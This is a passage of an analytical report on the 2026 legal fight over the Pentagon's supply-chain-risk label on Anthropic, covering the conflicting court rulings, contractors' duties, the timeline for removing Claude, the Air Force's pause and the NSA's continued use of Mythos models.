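The ruling supports the reasoning behind both parts of the memo. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk whether the department or its contractors used it. The ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, but it does not establish that every contractor must sign a certification.

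### Why did the courts disagree?

The courts disagreed largely because the two statutes are worded differently. Under § 4713, the D.C. Circuit majority could rely on limits that Anthropic had openly stated. Lin, applying § 3252, looked for a reason to suspect secret sabotage and found none. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that statute's narrower definition.

The courts disagreed about free speech partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered the designation together with two angry posts and a government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation. The statutes can't explain this disagreement, since the same First Amendment applies in both cases.

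The courts also seem to have considered different speech. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. The D.C. Circuit majority said the Pentagon had not acted because of the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology." That is easy to believe, but it doesn't fully answer Lin, because Hegseth could have been indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation and still have wanted to punish it for criticizing him in public.

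Amodei announced the refusal publicly, so it is hard to separate from the criticism. Lin has the better evidence on this point, because Michael treated the public dispute itself as raising the risk in his memo. The D.C. Circuit's explanation would be more persuasive if the Pentagon had only ended its contract.

The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to give Anthropic advance notice. Lin relied on earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company." Under those decisions, the government must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labeling it a security risk, unless it has a specific need to act urgently. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after labeling it.

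The majority added that any failure to follow § 4713's notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost. This reasoning is weak because Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final," and an official who has publicly committed himself may be much harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided. His refusal in June is therefore poor evidence of what an earlier hearing might have achieved.

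### Did contractors still have to remove Claude and certify?

Companies still had to comply with the Pentagon's request if their contracts required it. No ruling canceled those duties for every company, though whether a particular company had to comply depended on which of the Pentagon's powers the request relied on.

The Pentagon's freedom to choose its own suppliers was never in serious doubt, and both courts accepted that it could stop using Claude. A component therefore had no good reason to stop removing it after any of the four rulings.

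The Pentagon's power over contractors is more limited. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and Lin struck it down. She also found nothing in § 3252 that would support a ban as broad as the March memo's, which covered every defense contract.

But the Pentagon can also set terms for what it buys. A ruling against the § 3252 designation did not automatically undo a contract change barring Claude that a company had agreed to. A company that had received only a questionnaire citing § 3252 was in a better position to object, particularly after 27 August. It could ask whether the customer was now relying on § 4713, a contract term or neither.

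The September ruling strengthened requests based on § 4713, but it did not make the designation the kind of FASCSA order that triggers the FAR clause. Neither court required companies to stop using Claude in work for civilian customers. A contractor could truthfully limit its certification to its Pentagon work, even after Anthropic lost in Washington.

### Where do the cases stand?

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or through the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility. It also renews its free speech claim and says Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with "a single conclusory sentence."

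Anthropic's complaint about fair procedure may be the hardest for the court to answer. The company says it received less protection than the court's own precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organizations, and Lin had read those precedents the same way. Full courts often take cases to resolve conflicts with their earlier decisions.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse said the full court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but three is a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few petitions for rehearing by the full court.

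Rehearing would not by itself suspend the designation. If the full court then adopted Henderson's reading of § 4713, it would probably strike down the designation. If Anthropic won only on procedure, contractors could still face the same exclusion. In Hesai's case and two about alleged terrorist groups, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but left the labels in place while the government reconsidered.

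If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it, normally within 90 days.

In California, the government had appealed only the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would need to appeal the judgment as well. It had until 26 October to do so, but it is unclear whether it did.

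A successful appeal could revive the § 3252 designation, but Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic would be much harder to revive because the government has conceded that no statute supports it. If Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon still would not have to resume using Claude. Contractors that had agreed to exclude Claude would have to check their contracts, and perhaps ask for another modification, before using it on Pentagon work again.

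## Was the removal finished on time, and were exemptions used?

By 5 October 2026, the Pentagon was saying it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Davies's April memo had set a deadline of 29 September, which the department either met or missed by a few days. It had not finished by 2 September, when the March memo's 180 days ran out.

There is no public record of an exemption from Davies's order. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, kept using Anthropic's Mythos models well into the removal period. According to press reports, its permission came from the White House and one of Anthropic's programs, not from Davies.

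### Progress from March to October

The removal started slowly. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted an estimate from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the war on Iran. On that estimate, the move could not begin before mid-April, and preparation would take at least 42 of the March memo's 180 days.

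Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, with 113 days left before the deadline.

By mid-August, officials said that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude for Government, the version adapted for classified networks, now ran on other companies' models. They also said the Pentagon had stopped all use of Anthropic's tools in Maven. Both claims appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

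On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael gave reporters a lower figure, saying that "about 90%" of the move was complete. Vincent reported that Michael also said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest was on track for the end of the month.

The two figures may differ because the August officials counted systems that had a replacement, while Michael counted the work that had moved. A system can have ChatGPT installed while some of its users still send their work to Claude. The August officials may instead have rounded up. Michael's figure deserves more trust because he had led the fight with Anthropic and had reason to give a higher one. Davies's order also applied to unclassified systems, which neither figure covers.

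If the move began in mid-April, the Pentagon had averaged about 0.6 percentage points a day and could finish the last tenth in 19 days at a slightly slower pace. But the systems left until last are often the hard ones.

On 5 October the BBC published "Pentagon stops using Anthropic tools after blacklisting company, BBC told," by Hays and Bush. The Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's own sources said that Claude had been in Maven the week before.

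| Deadline | Origin | Did the Pentagon meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Hegseth's limit of six months | No. Two weeks later about a tenth of the classified work had still to move |
| 2 September | March memo | No, for the same reason, though the April memo had replaced this deadline |
| 29 September | April memo | Uncertain. The Pentagon's statement came six days later, and the BBC's sources placed Claude in Maven that week or just before |

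A Korean summary of the BBC's article overstates the delay. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude ran in so many systems. That reason is plausible and fits what Stanley said in March, but the two-month figure is wrong, since 5 October is only 39 days after the earliest of the three deadlines. If the Pentagon's statement was true, it missed the April memo's deadline by at most six days.

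### Was Claude still in Maven?

Michael's account is hard to reconcile with the BBC's. If Maven had moved "months ago" as of early September, Claude should not still have been there at the end of that month.

Officials told the New York Times in August that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools, which gives Michael's account some support. That support is limited because the officials were anonymous and may have been repeating the same internal report, or may have included Michael himself. His timing is possible, since the Pentagon was testing replacements in early June and could have switched Maven over in June or July, which would be "months ago" by September.

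The BBC's sources were also anonymous, but they contradicted a claim that the Pentagon wanted people to believe, and they gave a recent date.

Both accounts could be roughly true if "transitioned" was meant loosely. Maven is a large platform with many users and functions. Palantir could have made ChatGPT or Grok the normal choice while leaving Claude available for a few tasks, or in a part of the platform that few people used. Michael would then have been right about most of the work but wrong to say "all." This seems the most likely explanation, although nobody has confirmed it. Leaving Claude available would not have satisfied Davies, who had ordered the products removed.

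Whether the Pentagon missed its deadline then depends on a difference of a day or two. Monday 28 September was the start of the week before the BBC's article, and the deadline was the next day. If Palantir removed the last of Claude from Maven on that Monday, the BBC's sources were right and the Pentagon was still on time.

### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with several suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. AESOP Academy (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX, Oracle and Reflection, a startup whose models customers can download and run themselves. The companies accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused.

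Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the lead among AI companies changes every month. This is a sound reason to use several models, but it has little to do with supply chain risk, and the Pentagon could have kept Claude as one of those models.

The new arrangement seems to bring models in quickly. One Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If that is typical, the work presumably took until October because the military had to retest each program it had built around Claude with a model that may respond differently to the same instructions, rather than because choosing and installing a model was slow.

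There is little evidence from users. Michael said the change had "been great," but his account of what Maven's users preferred was second-hand and supported his own policy. Vincent also spoke to officials who use GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT and Grok had recently become available. One liked the tools enough to refuse work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The official who got far more done with Claude at home warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey."

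That second official complained mostly about the limits of GenAI.mil rather than the replacement models. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still negotiating over adding Claude to the platform when they fell out, so its users had not lost Claude there. A fair test would involve asking the analysts who used Claude in Maven in February and something else in September, and only Michael has publicly reported what they think.

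### The Air Force told contractors to stand by

In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, giving them until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products from the software they use for weapons and control systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory had set the same deadline in its notice of 9 July. According to the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Air Force warned in the letter that a company that failed to do this would put all its Pentagon business at risk.

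About a month later the Air Force told contractors to "stand by." For now, it said, they were "not required to remove" from their inventory Anthropic products or services that connect with Air Force systems and networks. The instruction could change again, depending on the lawsuits.

So the 1 September deadline stopped applying about two weeks early, at least for the contractors that received the message. The wording was broad enough to cover the laboratory's contractors too, but a careful company would have checked with its contracting officer before relying on it. The laboratory's separate 1 August deadline for reporting any use of Anthropic's products had probably passed by then. The Air Force may therefore have learned where its contractors used Claude and then let them keep using it.

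A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic's products across the department was absolute. The pause was compatible with that order in August, because the Air Force had set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's and could delay without missing the Pentagon's, but it no longer was on 29 September. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon on 25 September gave the Air Force grounds to restore its instruction, but there is no public report that it did.

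The pause was more useful to contractors than an exemption, because they didn't need to find a military sponsor or justify keeping Claude. It was also unfair to companies that had acted promptly, since a contractor that rebuilt its software in July had spent money that a slower competitor saved, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

The lawsuits that the Air Force's message depended on are not over. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" and describes the Pentagon and Anthropic as still at an impasse. A contractor deciding that month whether to pay for a replacement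 had to allow for another reversal.

No public figures appear to show how many contractors certified that they had complied, admitted to using Claude or missed their deadlines. The Pentagon's statement to the BBC concerned its own use. Lockheed Martin, one of the companies that received the Air Force's letter, told a newspaper only that it follows the department's direction and expected "minimal impacts," because it does not depend on a single language model for any of its work. This was not a certification, and a company with fewer alternatives might have answered differently or, more likely, not at all.

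### How the National Security Agency kept Mythos

Mythos is a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released the first, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations in April, after Davies had ordered the company's products removed. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model.

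An office was allowed to keep running an old version of Claude in April because the 180 days had not run out. But a period for removing a supplier's products does not obviously allow a component to adopt more of them, so the NSA's use of a new Anthropic model needed some further explanation even before 29 September.

In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), another reprint from the New York Times, reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to continue using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation. The reason was a shortage of computer chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies' classified data centers lacked, while Anthropic's Mythos could also run on older chips. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also did not cover the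 NSA.

The NSA could have made a good case to Davies for an exemption, because the work was important to national security and the agency could show concretely why the obvious alternative would not run. But the officials who described the decision attributed it to Wiles and did not mention Davies, a risk mitigation plan or the memo.

Officials also said that Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract for the NSA that left out the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard and kept the model away from Americans' data. White House officials thought the standard was unnecessary for intelligence agencies, which already face legal limits on collecting information about Americans. The White House was therefore ready to accept something close to one of the two limits over which the Pentagon had cut Anthropic off, and it wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

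Michael tried to separate the two matters, calling Mythos a "national security moment" but saying the Pentagon would not use Anthropic as a vendor, according to MeriTalk. That distinction was hard to maintain for the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and had become harder by June. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) described Anthropic's engineers working directly with NSA officials and building custom applications for them.

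Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, because of export controls rather than Davies's order. The administration had imposed the controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company pulled back their release. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited one person who said the agency might still use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

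The same report contains the clearest evidence of where some of the permission came from. The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations early access to the model. An unnamed US official told this to an editor at The Economist, who posted it on X. If this is right, the teams were relying on an arrangement with the supplier, not an exemption from the CIO.

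The administration eased the export controls about two weeks after imposing them. In August, officials told the New York Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament." Meanwhile, the Pentagon was forbidding the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and for writing code.

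The White House had also been working on more formal ways around the designation. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described draft guidance in April that would let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models. The president's June memorandum on AI created waivers of up to a year. The NSA may have received a waiver, though no report says so, and it would not have been an exemption from Davies's order.

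The NSA's use of Mythos also complicates the Pentagon's October statement. The last public account of that use dates from August. If the agency still had the model on 5 October, the department had not stopped using Anthropic's products, even if it had removed them from Maven. The NSA may have stopped using Mythos by then, or the Pentagon may have left the agency out of its count.

### Did anyone receive an exemption?

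There is no public record that any component asked Davies for an exemption, or that she granted or refused one, although Franklin Turner predicted "a flurry of waiver requests" in March.

Exemptions may still have been granted, since nothing in the reported rule makes Davies's decisions public. The work most likely to qualify is classified, and a command that needed Claude had little to gain from announcing an exemption while Hegseth was calling the company a danger. A refusal would be even less likely to become public, since both Davies and the component that asked would have reasons to keep it quiet.

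The Pentagon's statements count against widespread exemptions. In September Michael expected to finish moving all the classified work by the end of the month, which would mean that no classified system kept Claude into the winter. If the October statement was accurate, no component was using an exemption by then. Claude's reported presence in Maven is not good evidence of an exemption, because Maven did not need one until 29 September, and a delay of a few days is a simpler explanation for its presence after that date.

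The April memo may have removed most of the demand for exemptions. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still depended on Claude. The March memo's deadline would have passed eight days earlier, so the components doing that work would have needed exemptions, and Davies would have had to decide which of them were "rare and extraordinary." Because she had restarted the 180 days in April, they could finish the move without asking her for exemptions.
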